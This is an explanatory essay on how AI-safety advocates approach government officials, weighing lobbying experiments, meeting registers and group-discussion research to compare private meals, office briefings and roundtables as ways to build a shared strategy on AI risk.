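# Building one-on-one relationships with government professionals to reach a shared strategy on AI risk

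## The officials, the AI safety community and the claim to be tested

Some researchers and campaigners believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill very large numbers of people or permanently escape human control, either because someone misuses it or because of what the systems themselves do. They call this catastrophic AI risk. The AI safety community is the loose network of researchers, advocates and funders who organise their work around this risk. Parts of the community have spent most of a decade trying to interest governments in it by publishing papers, running press campaigns and convening roundtables, which are discussions among roughly eight to thirty invited people, usually with an agenda.

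Some of them now think the way to reach an official who has never taken part in the field is for one person to have lunch or coffee with the official more than once and help with the official's current work. They think this does more than a seat at a roundtable. How plausible that sounds depends a good deal on the official.

### Who the officials are

A government professional is anyone whose paid job is to make, draft, advise on or carry out government policy. The term covers people with very different powers.

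Civil servants are politically neutral employees who stay when ministers change. They mostly draft and advise. For example, officials wrote a briefing for Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, before he met Nick Clegg of Meta. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) later published it after a freedom of information request. Civil servants seldom decide major policies, but whoever writes the briefing shapes what the minister has in mind going into a meeting, and can delay a proposal for months by asking for a legal opinion or a better costing.

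Political advisers are temporary appointees who serve one minister or head of government personally. They are called special advisers in the UK and cabinet advisers in France and Brussels. They cannot sign anything, but they can tell the minister whether an idea deserves ten minutes. Werner Stengg, who works in the cabinet of the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had 200 meetings with 177 outside parties, according to the Public Affairs Council (PAC, 2026). In EUmatrix's *Commission Stakeholder Outreach Index*, which covers November 2024 to February 2026, commissioners handled between 34% (Ursula von der Leyen) and 85% (Michael McGrath) of outside contact themselves. For some commissioners, the usual point of contact is therefore an adviser.

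Staffers work for an elected legislator or a legislative committee. They draft questions and amendments and often decide which visitors their employer sees. According to the interview *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, some US congressional staffers in 2023 asked a visitor what a large language model was, and a few shared work their offices were drafting.

Officials of international bodies draft texts that member states then negotiate. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Segerie (2026), co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), gives an example from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. He writes that a working group there was drafting a report on "red lines", limits that AI should never cross. The draft covered how people use AI but not how AI systems themselves behave. By his account, CeSIA objected and wrote the missing section, which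 was added.

The officials most worth spending time with vary by country. In France, Segerie argues, AI policy is decided in the president's office, the prime minister's office and a few ministries, where perhaps three or four people matter and all of them know each other. Briefing a cabinet adviser there is therefore worth far more than briefing a member of parliament. Segerie thinks work on parliamentarians makes more sense in the UK, because prime ministers come from the legislature and backbenchers can force a government to act. Segerie also concedes that access to the executive can disappear on election day.

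Outsiders can lose track of their government contacts even without an election. In July 2026 the UK government abolished DSIT and split up its work. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, kept the job but moved to the Cabinet Office (Privacy Laws & Business, *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, 2026), with a second base in the business department (Howse and Figueiredo, *UK's AI strategy gains prominence with minister now at center of government*, 2026). An outsider who had spent a year getting to know the department would still have had the same minister to deal with, but would have had to find out where everyone else had moved.

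### How the community came to deal with governments

In 2018 the AI safety community had not settled whether to talk to governments at all. At an effective altruism conference that year, Jade Leung and Seth Baum debated whether to engage the US national security establishment (Leung and Baum, 2018, *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*). Leung was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Baum ran a think tank, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

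Baum rejected the argument for keeping quiet, which was that an official who hears that AI could take over the world and kill everyone may remember only the first part and pursue that power. Baum thought it was too late to keep quiet because the idea had been in the headlines for years. The officials Baum met had heard it and were not concerned, because it seemed unlikely or too far off. So Baum talked to them about AI that acts unpredictably and causes unintended harm, often in connection with nuclear weapons, a field where Baum had a track record and where people already think about rare and very severe events.

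Leung was warier, arguing that national security bodies were probably better able to exploit the technology than people assumed, and that there was no precedent for their taking up a long-term risk story without turning it into a search for military advantage. The two did agree that trust takes a long time to build, which is a reason to start before one needs it. Richard Ngo has since raised a similar worry, arguing that raising awareness without concrete proposals can lead to more racing and new AI companies. Segerie partly accepts this objection.

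Meanwhile, most of the money went into institutions and people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and that this spending created a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US federal government. There was a good reason to put research first. *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to AI UK* says that a decade ago the field was speculative and it was unclear what better legislation would look like.

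Direct meetings increased from 2023, first with visits to congressional staffers and then, from December 2024, with briefings of UK parliamentarians by the campaign group ControlAI. ControlAI wanted the danger to become common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that the others know. Researchers still outnumber advocates in US AI governance by about 3.6 to one, based on the figure Segerie uses.

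Segerie divides this activity into an outsider game and an insider game. Outsiders work through the press, open letters and public statements. They can say what they believe about extinction or loss of control, and they measure their success by press mentions and people reached. Insiders speak directly with whoever is in charge of AI in a given administration and try to be useful to that person. They choose their words carefully and settle for small improvements, and hardly anyone sees their work. Segerie estimates that about 70% of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters to a single policymaker.

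Segerie calls the two types caricatures and warns that the distinctions between insider and outsider, invisible and visible, and executive and legislative are separate, though they tend to occur together. For example, a ControlAI briefing for a member of parliament takes a rather insider approach, but it is aimed at the legislature and is fairly public.

The insider case is hard to assess because the work happens out of public view. Segerie lists a dozen or so results that somebody must have brought about in private, such as the wording of a G7 declaration, but says CeSIA was absent from the vast majority of those discussions. A colleague objected that outside pressure may have made the discussions possible, and Segerie partially agreed. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI argues that officials copy only the phrases in an insider's memo that they already found acceptable, so an insider who counts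 copied phrases may be measuring how much government has influenced the insider.

### How scarce the contact is

The argument for more personal contact starts from the belief that there is very little of it. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Segerie estimates that a majority of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers worldwide have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and thinks this is the main reason they are not worried. Segerie runs an organisation whose work is holding such conversations, and tells readers to discount these claims for that reason.

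The number comes from Segerie's own meetings, not a survey. In those meetings, at least a third of the policymakers from international forums did not know that serious people see a big problem. Colleagues often told Segerie that an institution was "already covered", which could turn out to mean that one person had given one talk there in 2023.

A rival explanation is that officials have heard the argument and aren't convinced. Baum's contacts in 2018 seem to fit this explanation. The American policy writer Dean Ball left the 2026 AI summit in Delhi with a similar impression, that global policy circles consider talk of very powerful AI slightly impolite because they hear it as an American imperial idea. Segerie replies that Ball still changed some minds there. A first conversation might achieve a lot if officials are unworried because nobody has talked to them, but if they have already weighed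 the argument, later conversations will need to offer something new.

Segerie also points to a count of meetings at the European Commission, where industry had seven times as many as civil society. The count comes from *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. The investigation came out that November, so the count doesn't cover the full year. Members of the European Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI by mid-October, 185 with industry and about one in ten with civil society.

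This is strong evidence of who gets the Commission's time, but weak evidence of who talks to it about catastrophic risk, because the researchers did not count conversations on that subject. Some of the 84 industry meetings may well have touched on it, and some of the 12 others may not have, since "civil society" includes digital rights groups with quite different concerns. Corporate Europe Observatory itself thought that talk of existential risk had served the big companies by getting them political access and drawing attention away from present harms.

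Newer European figures show a similar pattern, though they don't repeat the earlier analysis. Large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission in the first half of 2025, 58 of them on AI (Marinescu, *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*, 2025). Across all subjects, 13 commissioners held 84% of their 2025 meetings with business and 7.8% with civil society (The Good Lobby, *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda*, 2026). Non-governmental organisations accounted for 16% of cabinet members' meetings, down from 22% in the previous term (The Good Lobby, *Who gets access to the EU Commission*).

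lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings related to AI in UK government disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. DSIT ministers held 314 of them, in which industry voices outnumbered others 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with DSIT ministers, while everyone outside industry had 28. The totals depend on which meetings the writers classed as AI-related. Both writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they invited ControlAI to comment on their draft.

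DSIT's (2026) official list for October to December 2025 makes the imbalance at least plausible. It has 61 entries between 7 October and 24 November for Narayan, then the AI minister at DSIT. A dozen list AI infrastructure as a purpose. Three refer to AI safety: one with the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, one with Stanford University, and one with the Montreal institute Mila about the International AI Safety Report. When a parliamentarian asked in January 2026 about lobbying by AI companies, Narayan replied that the government engages with companies, academics and civil society groups (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The list shows meetings with all three, but in very unequal numbers.

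The larger problem is that all these counts are incomplete. For UK special advisers, DSIT's return covers gifts, hospitality received and meetings with senior media figures. A lunch that a lobbyist paid for should therefore appear as hospitality, but an ordinary meeting with a lobbyist or a safety researcher would not appear. The UK count of ministerial meetings also misses informal contact. Private meetings, in which one official talks with one or two outsiders and nobody publishes a record of what was said, are almost exactly what the registers miss. The registers therefore can neither confirm nor refute Segerie's estimate.

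### Four claims in one

The advice to repeatedly take an official to lunch contains four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. One person is better than a group. An official takes in more, or admits more doubt, with one or two outsiders than at a roundtable.
2. An informal setting is better than an office. The same people do better over a meal than across a desk.
3. Talking first about other subjects is better than starting with AI risk.
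4. Repeated contact is better than one meeting.

A monthly lunch has all four features, so when a lunch goes well, it is hard to tell which feature helped. Perhaps none did, since officials who accept a third invitation were probably interested to begin with. "Better" also needs to be defined by an outcome, because an official might enjoy the lunch and remember the argument, yet change nothing in the draft they are working on.

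Advocates' own experience already shows that the claims are separable. Segerie praises AI Safety Connect, whose team ran very large events alongside the international AI summits and had policymakers listen to a researcher who puts the chance of doom above 99%. Some left shaken, although they heard this in a crowd and with no gradual introduction to the subject. Repeated meetings also don't have to be informal. DSIT's (2026) list of senior officials' meetings includes a "regular update meeting" with the Confederation of British Industry, the employers' organisation, and that meeting sounds formal.

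Segerie bases the case for repeated meetings on a study of doorstep canvassing, in which ten-minute conversations shifted attitudes very little, by about 0.08 standard deviations. Segerie infers that half an hour with a minister's busy chief of staff should achieve almost nothing. That may be true, but it is only a reason not to rely on a single meeting. The study doesn't show whether the effects of five meetings would add up.

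### What a shared strategy would require

The stated aim of these relationships is a shared strategy, in which officials and outsiders agree on what the risk is, what to do about it and who does which part, and both sides have shaped the agreement. This requires more than persuasion. Segerie describes a ladder for policymakers, who first learn that serious people see a problem, then become convinced, then actively push for safety, and finally push for it even when doing so hurts them personally or politically. Segerie proposes judging the work by how many minds it changes. The ladder covers only officials, and has no step where an outsider drops a favourite proposal after learning that it duplicates a duty already in force or that no agency has the staff to check compliance.

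Adopting an official's vocabulary, as Alfour suspects insiders of doing, doesn't meet the requirement either. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* offers a better model. It advises taking officials' level of interest as given and looking for measures that reduce AI risk and also serve their other goals. The measures must actually serve those goals, not just be labelled as if they did. An outsider therefore has to learn what the goals are and drop some favoured proposals that don't serve them.

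Baum, for example, learned from studying military aviation that fighter aircraft gain a good deal from more capable AI, while the slow bombers that carry nuclear weapons gain little. The new American bomber then in development would be able to fly without a crew, but planners expected to keep a human aboard on nuclear missions in case something went wrong. An outsider who came to recommend caution about AI and nuclear weapons would have found that the plans already included some, and could have asked the planners how they reached that decision.

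## Choosing between a private meeting, a meal and a roundtable

The setting may affect how a nuclear planner answers an outsider who asks why planners meant to keep a human aboard a bomber. The planner might be franker over lunch than in an office meeting, and might give a much duller answer in a seminar room with twenty people from other institutions listening.

In the seminar room, the planner represents the air force. The organisers may promise that nobody will attribute remarks outside the room, but everyone inside still knows who made them, so it is safest for the planner to repeat the published position. Basic questions also become embarrassing to ask. The congressional staffers who asked a visitor in 2023 what a large language model was might well have kept quiet in front of a panel of people who build them.

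In a private meeting or over lunch, nobody else is there to object if the outsider exaggerates, and an official new to the subject may be unable to tell. At a roundtable, the official can hear experts disagree and learn which other departments are worried.

The evidence on how much officials hold back in groups is mostly anecdotal. Psychologists have looked much more closely at a related problem, the tendency of people in groups to talk about what they all already know.

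### What groups spend their time on

The standard experiment uses a "hidden profile". Researchers give each member of a small group part of the information about a choice, and divide it so that every member starts out preferring the wrong option. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates. Candidate A has six merits and three faults, and candidate B has three merits and six faults, so A is clearly better. All three judges know A's three faults and B's three merits. Each judge also knows two of A's merits and two of B's faults that the other judges don't. Each therefore sees two merits and three faults in A, and three merits and two faults in B, and picks B. They can discover the mistake only by telling each other what each of them alone knows.

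Groups mostly fail to bring out what individual members know. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) pooled 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Discussion tilted towards information everyone already had, with a correlation of 0.69, where an even split of time would have given one near zero. For problems with no demonstrably right answer, as most policy problems are, the correlation was 0.86, although that figure comes from only four studies. Groups that did bring out what individual members knew performed better, with a correlation of 0.50.

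Lu and colleagues pooled 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their main result, that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when researchers split the information among members than when every member had all of it. Larger groups also spent a bigger share of their discussion on information everyone already had. The studies behind that pattern compared groups of about three with groups of about eight, the size of a small roundtable.

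Suppose that in a group discussion of AI, a researcher knows how a model behaved in an unpublished test, and a civil servant knows that the agency responsible for such models has two inspectors. Everyone at the table has read the same newspaper stories about AI, and the experiments suggest that these stories will take up much of the two hours. *Making better decisions in groups* describes a similar problem in grant panels, whose members come from different fields and may dwell on an applicant's track record because all of them can judge it.

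The same review explains how people who are unsure copy each other. A trader who doesn't know what an asset is worth sees others buying and reasonably infers that they know something. An official who knows little about catastrophic AI risk and sees fifteen calm colleagues around a table could infer that there is nothing to worry about, even though some of those colleagues may be calm because they made the same inference.

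The evidence supports the claim that when only one person in a room knows something, the others probably won't learn it unless somebody asks. It doesn't quite show that lunch is a better choice than a roundtable. The laboratory groups had to agree on one decision, whereas most roundtables decide nothing. The studies also compared groups with other groups rather than with pairs, and two people can easily spend an hour discussing things they both already knew.

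The chair can go round the table and ask each person for one thing they think nobody else there knows, which would take perhaps twenty minutes. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups shared more information when the discussion was structured (a correlation of 0.41), for example when researchers told members to go through all the information before deciding, or used a format in which everyone had to take part.

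### The restaurant experiment

*Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) reports the nearest thing to a test of meeting over a meal. The researchers worked with a lobbying firm that randomly divided California's state legislators into three groups. The firm asked one group to meet in their Capitol offices, asked another to meet in a local restaurant, and left the third alone. The lobbyist sometimes met the legislator and sometimes a staffer. The request was the same in both places, which was for the legislator to support a particular state policy and say so on one of their social media accounts.

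*When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, a Good Authority article by the same four researchers for general readers, reports that legislators in the restaurant group were more than 25 percentage points more likely to express public support than either those in the office group or those whom nobody had contacted. The office meetings therefore seem to have had almost no effect on public support.

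That is a very large effect for one meal, but the sample was small. California has 120 state legislators, so each group had about 40 members, and a 25-point difference is about ten legislators. If, for example, 2 of the 40 legislators in the no-contact group and 12 of the 40 in the restaurant group had posted their support, the usual 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 9 to 41 points. On those numbers, the restaurant very probably helped, but it would be hard to say how much.

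The size of the effect is also unclear. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) cite the same experiment as showing an increase of 12 points, and don't explain how they got the number. The 12 may be an intent-to-treat effect, which counts everyone the firm invited, while the 25 counts only those who came. But that would mean only about half of the invited legislators came (12 divided by 25 is 0.48), and Grose and colleagues describe the share who agreed to meet as quite high in both groups.

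A better guess is that 12 points is the average effect across the office and restaurant groups. If the office meeting had no effect and the restaurant meeting added 25 points, the average effect of being lobbied would be 12.5. Camp and colleagues also introduce the figure as the effect of lobbying legislative staffers, without mentioning meals. If this guess is wrong and 12 points is the effect of the restaurant alone, the finding rests on about five legislators. Assuming two posts in the group without contact, as before, the interval would run from about −1 to 26 points and would no longer rule out that the meal had no effect.

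Good Authority offers several possible explanations for why meeting in a restaurant made a difference: legislators in their offices face constant interruptions, people outside the office have more time to form personal ties and tend to be in a better mood, and giving up the time shows that both sides take the matter seriously. The experiment can't show which of these mattered. If interruptions are the main problem, a walk or a borrowed meeting room down the street would work as well as a restaurant and avoid the question of who pays. Psychologists have run other experiments on whether eating together builds trust by itself.

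The most awkward finding for the AI safety community is that the restaurant worked least well on legislators whose ideology was far from the interest group's. USC CESR's *Social Lobbying* (2017), an early abstract for a talk at the University of Southern California, describes the same pattern, with ideological allies the most likely to be persuaded. The meal may therefore have worked largely by getting people who already agreed to say so in public. That would suit a lobbyist with a budget item to push, but someone who wants an official to form a first opinion about losing control of AI needs a different kind of change. However, an official who has never thought about the subject is neither an ally nor an opponent, so it is unclear which group in the California results they would resemble.

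The experiment also measured an outcome that most government professionals can't supply. A legislator can post support for a policy, but a politically neutral civil servant can't, and would show a change of mind, if at all, in the wording of a draft or a briefing. Because the lobbyist asked for only one meeting, the experiment can help show whether an informal setting works better than an office, but not whether a fifth lunch adds anything to the first or whether one guest is better than fifteen.

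Meals are a normal part of lobbying. Grose and colleagues also surveyed lobbyists in ten states, and 90% of those who answered had lobbied legislators in at least one social setting, such as a coffee shop, bar or restaurant. Only 316 of more than 6,000 replied, about 5%, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, a lunch invitation is unlikely to surprise an American state legislator, and other people who extend such invitations may already be getting some of the benefit that an AI researcher hopes for.

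### Lobbying without the meal

Camp and colleagues ran four lobbying experiments in two other state legislatures between 2016 and 2018 and found no effect in any of them. Only one of the four involved meeting anybody and none involved a restaurant, which limits the comparison people sometimes make with the California experiment.

The face-to-face experiment was in a southern state. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran who had once been an intern in the legislature, went to meetings of its Veterans' Caucus and interviewed legislators on his public access television show. He was well connected but not a highly paid professional. The researchers randomly assigned him 24 legislators and, for each one, four of 16 bills on veterans' affairs. He briefed 22 of the legislators in their offices. A staffer for the Veterans' Caucus gave the same information about the bills to 25 of the 29 legislators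 in a different random set.

The outcome was whether a legislator cosponsored a bill, meaning they formally put their name to it. Legislators cosponsored 16.3% of the bills on which nobody had briefed them, 13.5% of those the advocate had explained and 26.7% of those the staffer had explained. These figures exaggerate the staffer's advantage because, by chance, the draw had given the staffer too many briefings on two bills that were popular anyway. After Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, the advocate's effect was −1.2 points (standard error 2.1) and the staffer's shrank to 4.0 points (standard error 3.1). The staffer's 95% interval runs from about −2 to 10, so on this experiment alone the staffer may have had no effect either.

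The case for the staffer is stronger than that, because the same person had done similar work in the same legislature a year earlier. In Zelizer's (2018) *Legislating while Learning*, the staffer briefed 76 legislators one-on-one, again on a random four of 16 veterans' bills each. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others, a gain of 5.4 percentage points, or roughly one extra cosponsorship for every five meetings.

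These briefings involved no food and mostly no requests. The staffer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed the bills, gave them a page on what each bill would change and cost, and left out the views of other politicians and interest groups. The staffer also pointed out drafting flaws in one bill, and legislators who heard about them became less likely to cosponsor that bill and to vote for it.

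The experiments suggest that an office meeting with an outside advocate has little effect, but that one with somebody the legislature already trusts can have some. An AI safety researcher visiting a ministry is in the advocate's position. Explaining a point to the civil servant who writes the minister's briefing may therefore be more useful than explaining it to the minister, as long as the explanation stays intact when it is passed on. The experiments didn't test whether it would.

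The other three experiments are much weaker evidence about relationships. They took place in a northern state, where lobbyists for colleges and universities asked legislators to tweet their support for education funding and sent some of them about a page of information as well, by email and in one case also by post. In 2016, 1.4% of those who received the information tweeted, compared with 2.9% of those who received only the request. The figures were 2.4% and 3.4% in 2017, and nobody in either group tweeted in 2018. An interest group's phone call did no better in an earlier experiment by Yan, which Camp and colleagues mention, though calls from constituents may have had some effect.

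The 2017 experiment repeated the 2016 one with largely the same legislators, so Camp and colleagues could check whether two rounds of lobbying worked better than one. Of the legislators who received the information in both years, 1.2% tweeted, compared with 2.4% of those who received it in neither. Each group had 85 people, so that is one legislator compared with two. This doesn't show that repeated contact is useless, because two mailings a year apart have little in common with a monthly lunch.

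Camp and colleagues also point out that their lobbyists arrived after most of the content of the bills was final. Lobbying may matter more during drafting. This is a fair reason to expect more from early conversations with the civil servants who draft the bills, though it is unconfirmed.

### What a roundtable can do

In the same dissertation, Zelizer also tested group discussion in a caucus of first-term legislators from both parties. Its 16 members listed 45 bills they were willing to present to the others, and the caucus staff randomly picked one per member. Seven members didn't attend, so Zelizer dropped their bills and compared nine bills chosen for discussion with 16 others.

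Legislators from outside the presenter's party seemed to change most. Among those who attended, 38% cosponsored the average bill that the draw selected for discussion, compared with 10% for the average bill it did not select. Among attending members of the presenter's own party, the figures were 10% and 2%. Zelizer attributes the difference to how little legislators from different parties talk, which leaves them more to learn from each other.

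With more data, the effect became considerably smaller. Zelizer's later article, *Talking Shops*, covers two such experiments in successive years. Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs (2023) re-analysed it in *Talking*. Using Zelizer's own method, they reproduced a gain among attending legislators of 5.9 points for those from the other party (standard error 2.9) and 4.2 points for those from the presenter's own (standard error 3.9). With errors that large, it is no longer clear that discussion works better across party lines than within them. Among everyone who attended, the gain was 4.9 points. Bills that the caucus discussed were no more likely to pass.

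A group discussion moved the people in the room by about 5 points, and a private briefing by the caucus staffer moved legislators by about the same amount. This isn't a proper comparison, because the bills, the presenters and the legislators all differed. The group's presenters were also fellow legislators, who had chosen bills they thought suitable for a mixed audience. But if the effect per person really is similar, a roundtable takes much less time, since one presentation reaches everybody who comes and fifteen lunches take several weeks.

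The difficulty with a roundtable is getting people to come. The staffer briefed 74 of 76 legislators in person, while only nine of the 16 caucus members attended the meetings. The two situations again differ in several ways, and the staffer had the advantage of going to the legislators' offices. Still, it is easier to skip a roundtable, where few people notice an absence, than to stand someone up at a private meeting.

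Private briefings can also influence legislators who weren't briefed. In another part of the dissertation, Zelizer looked at legislators who shared an office. If the staffer had briefed only one of them on a bill, the other became about 4 points more likely to cosponsor it, compared with about 10 points for each legislator when both were briefed. The effect on the unbriefed officemate appeared only for bills that reached a vote, presumably because legislators then had to make up their minds and turned to whoever was nearest. But no legislator in the study shared an office with a member of the other party, so information from a private meeting probably spreads among people who think alike. A roundtable can bring together people with different views.

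A group that keeps meeting may do more than a single event. The legislature in Zelizer's study had a joint committee on veterans' affairs, which held hearings and worked with the state's veterans department. After the legislature abolished the committee in a wider reorganisation, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%, and the median senator's share fell from 15.9% to 10.5%. Zelizer found no similar decline for other bills. This before-and-after comparison had no random assignment, but it fits the idea that members had relied on the committee to tell them which bills were worth supporting.

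There is much less evidence about gatherings on AI. Segerie reports that some policymakers left AI Safety Connect's summit events shaken. That report would be more informative with a record of what they did in the following months and what similar officials who stayed away did. The UNESCO working group that added CeSIA's section to its draft is a more concrete case. A group with a text to finish has a specific use for an outsider's special knowledge, unlike a group holding an open-ended discussion of "the risks of AI".

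Large events may also be a good way to find people to have lunch with. An outsider who listens to fifteen officials for an afternoon can notice which of them asks a question that isn't in the briefing pack, and the organisers then don't need to have lunch with the other fourteen. A roundtable that seemed to achieve nothing may therefore have been quite useful, though this would be hard to see from feedback forms that participants fill in as they leave.

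### Matching the format to the purpose

None of the experiments described here compares a private lunch with a roundtable. The California experiment compares meetings in a restaurant with meetings in an office, and Zelizer's caucus experiments compare bills a group discussed with bills it didn't.

The missing experiment comparing lunches with roundtables would be simple in principle. Organisers with a list of interested officials could randomly invite half of them to lunch and the other half to a roundtable, with the same researcher and the same material, and check six months later whether anything had changed in the officials' work. But if 10% of roundtable guests and 25% of lunch guests went on to do something different, the organisers would need about 100 officials in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That might be feasible with legislative staffers or junior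 civil servants. It will never be possible in France, where Segerie thinks that three or four people matter, so anyone choosing a format there has to rely on weaker evidence.

The evidence suggests that the choice depends on the meeting's purpose. The table gives a reasonable first choice for each purpose and shows how well the evidence supports it.

| Purpose | Format to try first | Support for the choice |
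|---|---|---|
| Let an official who is new to AI ask basic questions | Private meeting, in any quiet place | Plausible, but none of these experiments tests it |
| Find out what limits an official's department | Private meeting away from colleagues | Indirect: Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch show that groups neglect what only one member knows, without showing that people reveal it in private |
| Get someone who already agrees to say so publicly | Meal | One experiment by Grose and colleagues, with about 40 legislators in each group |
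| Explain a technical point in a bill or draft | Office briefing by someone the official already trusts | Zelizer found a gain of about 5 points; the outside advocate studied by Camp and colleagues had no detectable effect |
| Combine what several departments know | Small roundtable whose chair asks each person for something new | Good laboratory evidence that structure helps, from groups unlike most roundtables |
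| Reach officials from an opposing camp | Group discussion led by one of their colleagues | Promising at first, but weaker in the larger data set that Lee-Whiting and colleagues re-analysed |
| Settle who will do what | Group meeting, once the main people have agreed in private | Reasoning only |
| Find people worth meeting again | Large event | Reasoning only |

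## Choosing whom to approach and getting a first meeting

Even a well-run lunch achieves little if the guest has no part in the decision. A former UK official, who spent about five years at the centre of government and also worked on AI policy, complains that advocates spend much of their time on people with hardly any influence. Their organisations then report a lot of "direct advocacy", most of it with these people.

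Junior people are also the easiest to meet. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a now-closed Washington advocacy group. He concedes that even the least welcome groups can often get a meeting or two with a junior staffer, because congressional offices would rather humour visitors than offend them. A group that judges itself by its number of meetings will therefore tend to accumulate courtesy meetings with junior staff instead of more useful ones.

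### Working back from a decision

One way to avoid this is to pick a decision first and then look for the people involved in it. Suppose a government is considering whether its AI safety institute should test models before companies release them. One person is drafting the proposal and another will sign it. The finance ministry has to agree to pay for the testers, and a government lawyer may say that the institute has no power to demand access. An outsider who knows the drafter, the lawyer and the finance official can find out where the proposal is stuck, while one who knows only the minister may hear just that it is making progress.

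Public records supply some of the names. In the UK, Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, shows what each member has said about AI. For the American executive branch, Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* uses an executive order and a presidential memorandum to set out which offices are responsible for which tasks and what is still unclear. Horizon needs this information because it runs a fellowship that places technology experts in government.

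Records like these usually show which office is responsible, but not whose opinion counts inside it. The simplest way to find out is to ask. Officials who have no power over a proposal can often say who does, so "Who else would have to agree to this?" is a good question for almost any first meeting.

Job titles are only a rough guide to influence in a congressional office. Akash Wasil visited congressional offices in 2023 and described the visits, under the name Orpheus, in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. He gives the usual order of influence as chief of staff, legislative director, legislative assistant, legislative correspondent, and then interns and fellows. But every member of Congress runs the office differently. If the legislative director treats an intern as the office's AI expert, that intern may matter more than the chief of staff.

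### The executive or the legislature

Segerie prefers to approach a few executive advisers in France because the executive decides more about AI policy there than parliament does. The president's office decides what an international AI summit will look like. The prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what the national AI safety institute does and what France puts on the G7 agenda. The main law on AI came from the EU, so the French parliament had less to decide.

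Segerie extends the argument to international bodies. There is no world parliament, and the people who negotiate at the G7 or the OECD work for governments. Officials also have to enforce the laws that parliaments pass. The EU's AI Act will achieve little if the European Commission's AI Office can't check compliance or the responsible commissioner won't fine anyone. The Act also leaves out military AI and systems that a company uses only internally, so any restraint on those will have to come from the executive branch of government.

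In the UK, ControlAI instead began with cold outreach to all lawmakers, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). Segerie gives constitutional reasons for working on parliament in the UK, but there was also a practical reason, since ministers were much harder to meet. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting over the period in which lgonza and a co-author counted 530 on AI. A small group with no contacts may be able to meet a hundred backbenchers but no ministers. ControlAI eventually briefed the prime minister's office, although it is unclear whether its support in parliament helped bring that about.

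Green-Lowe favors approaching the US Congress for a different reason, which is that its decisions last. A new president can cancel the last one's orders, as happened to President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and Congress can override state legislatures, but Congress rarely repeals its own laws. But it also rarely passes them. Three congressional offices accepted the Center's edits to their bills, and none of those bills passed. Wasil had the same impression, that Congress is very open to conversation but very unlikely to do anything. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* adds that advocacy can backfire by making AI policy partisan. That risk is presumably greater with elected politicians than with civil servants.

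One useful way to compare government bodies is to multiply how likely each is to act by how long its action would last. Nobody has good figures for either, but the exercise helps. A ministry may be likely to make a two-line change to its testing guidance that lasts three years, while a legislature may be unlikely to pass a statute that would last thirty. Someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems within three years should care much less about the statute's remaining twenty-seven years.

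Segerie also points out that one bad meeting does little harm in a parliament with hundreds of members, whereas three or four advisers who all know each other will hear about it. Wasil recommends practising in lower-stakes meetings, which in France could mean starting with members of parliament even if the eventual target is an adviser. If CeSIA had three times as many staff, Segerie would assign about a third of them to parliamentarians, because parliamentarians can ask committee questions and give an adviser political cover.

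Elections can remove both advisers and legislators. Civil servants are less likely to lose their posts this way, so it makes sense to get to know the civil servant who drafts for an adviser as well as the adviser.

### What a cold email can do

Wasil's visits are the best-documented case of someone getting meetings without contacts. Wasil was working with the Center for AI Safety and had done little policy work before. Most of the AI governance people Wasil asked had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Of the 10 to 20 people Wasil consulted, many thought the idea was important but confusing, several encouraged it, and one fairly prominent person advised against going.

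Wasil sent a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy. It described the Center's work and mentioned that Wasil was preparing a response to a government consultation on holding AI developers accountable. This led to some 50 to 70 meetings in May and June 2023, mostly with legislative assistants and correspondents and a few with legislative directors. Wasil doesn't say how many emails went out, so the response rate is unknown. Wasil thinks a different subject would have produced far fewer meetings, because AI had suddenly become important and few staffers knew much about it.

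In about 10% of offices, the member of Congress was very interested and thinking of introducing or helping to lead legislation. Wasil counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with a bill. Wasil thinks most of the trip's value probably came from finding the sympathetic staffers and starting to get to know them. Wasil noticed no trait that would have identified them beforehand, though it would be hard to notice one with only four people.

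An unanswered cold email is little evidence of whether a congressional office is interested, because offices receive so many messages. Noveck (2025) reports in written testimony to a congressional subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages and requests a year. That is about 415 a day for each of its 535 voting members.

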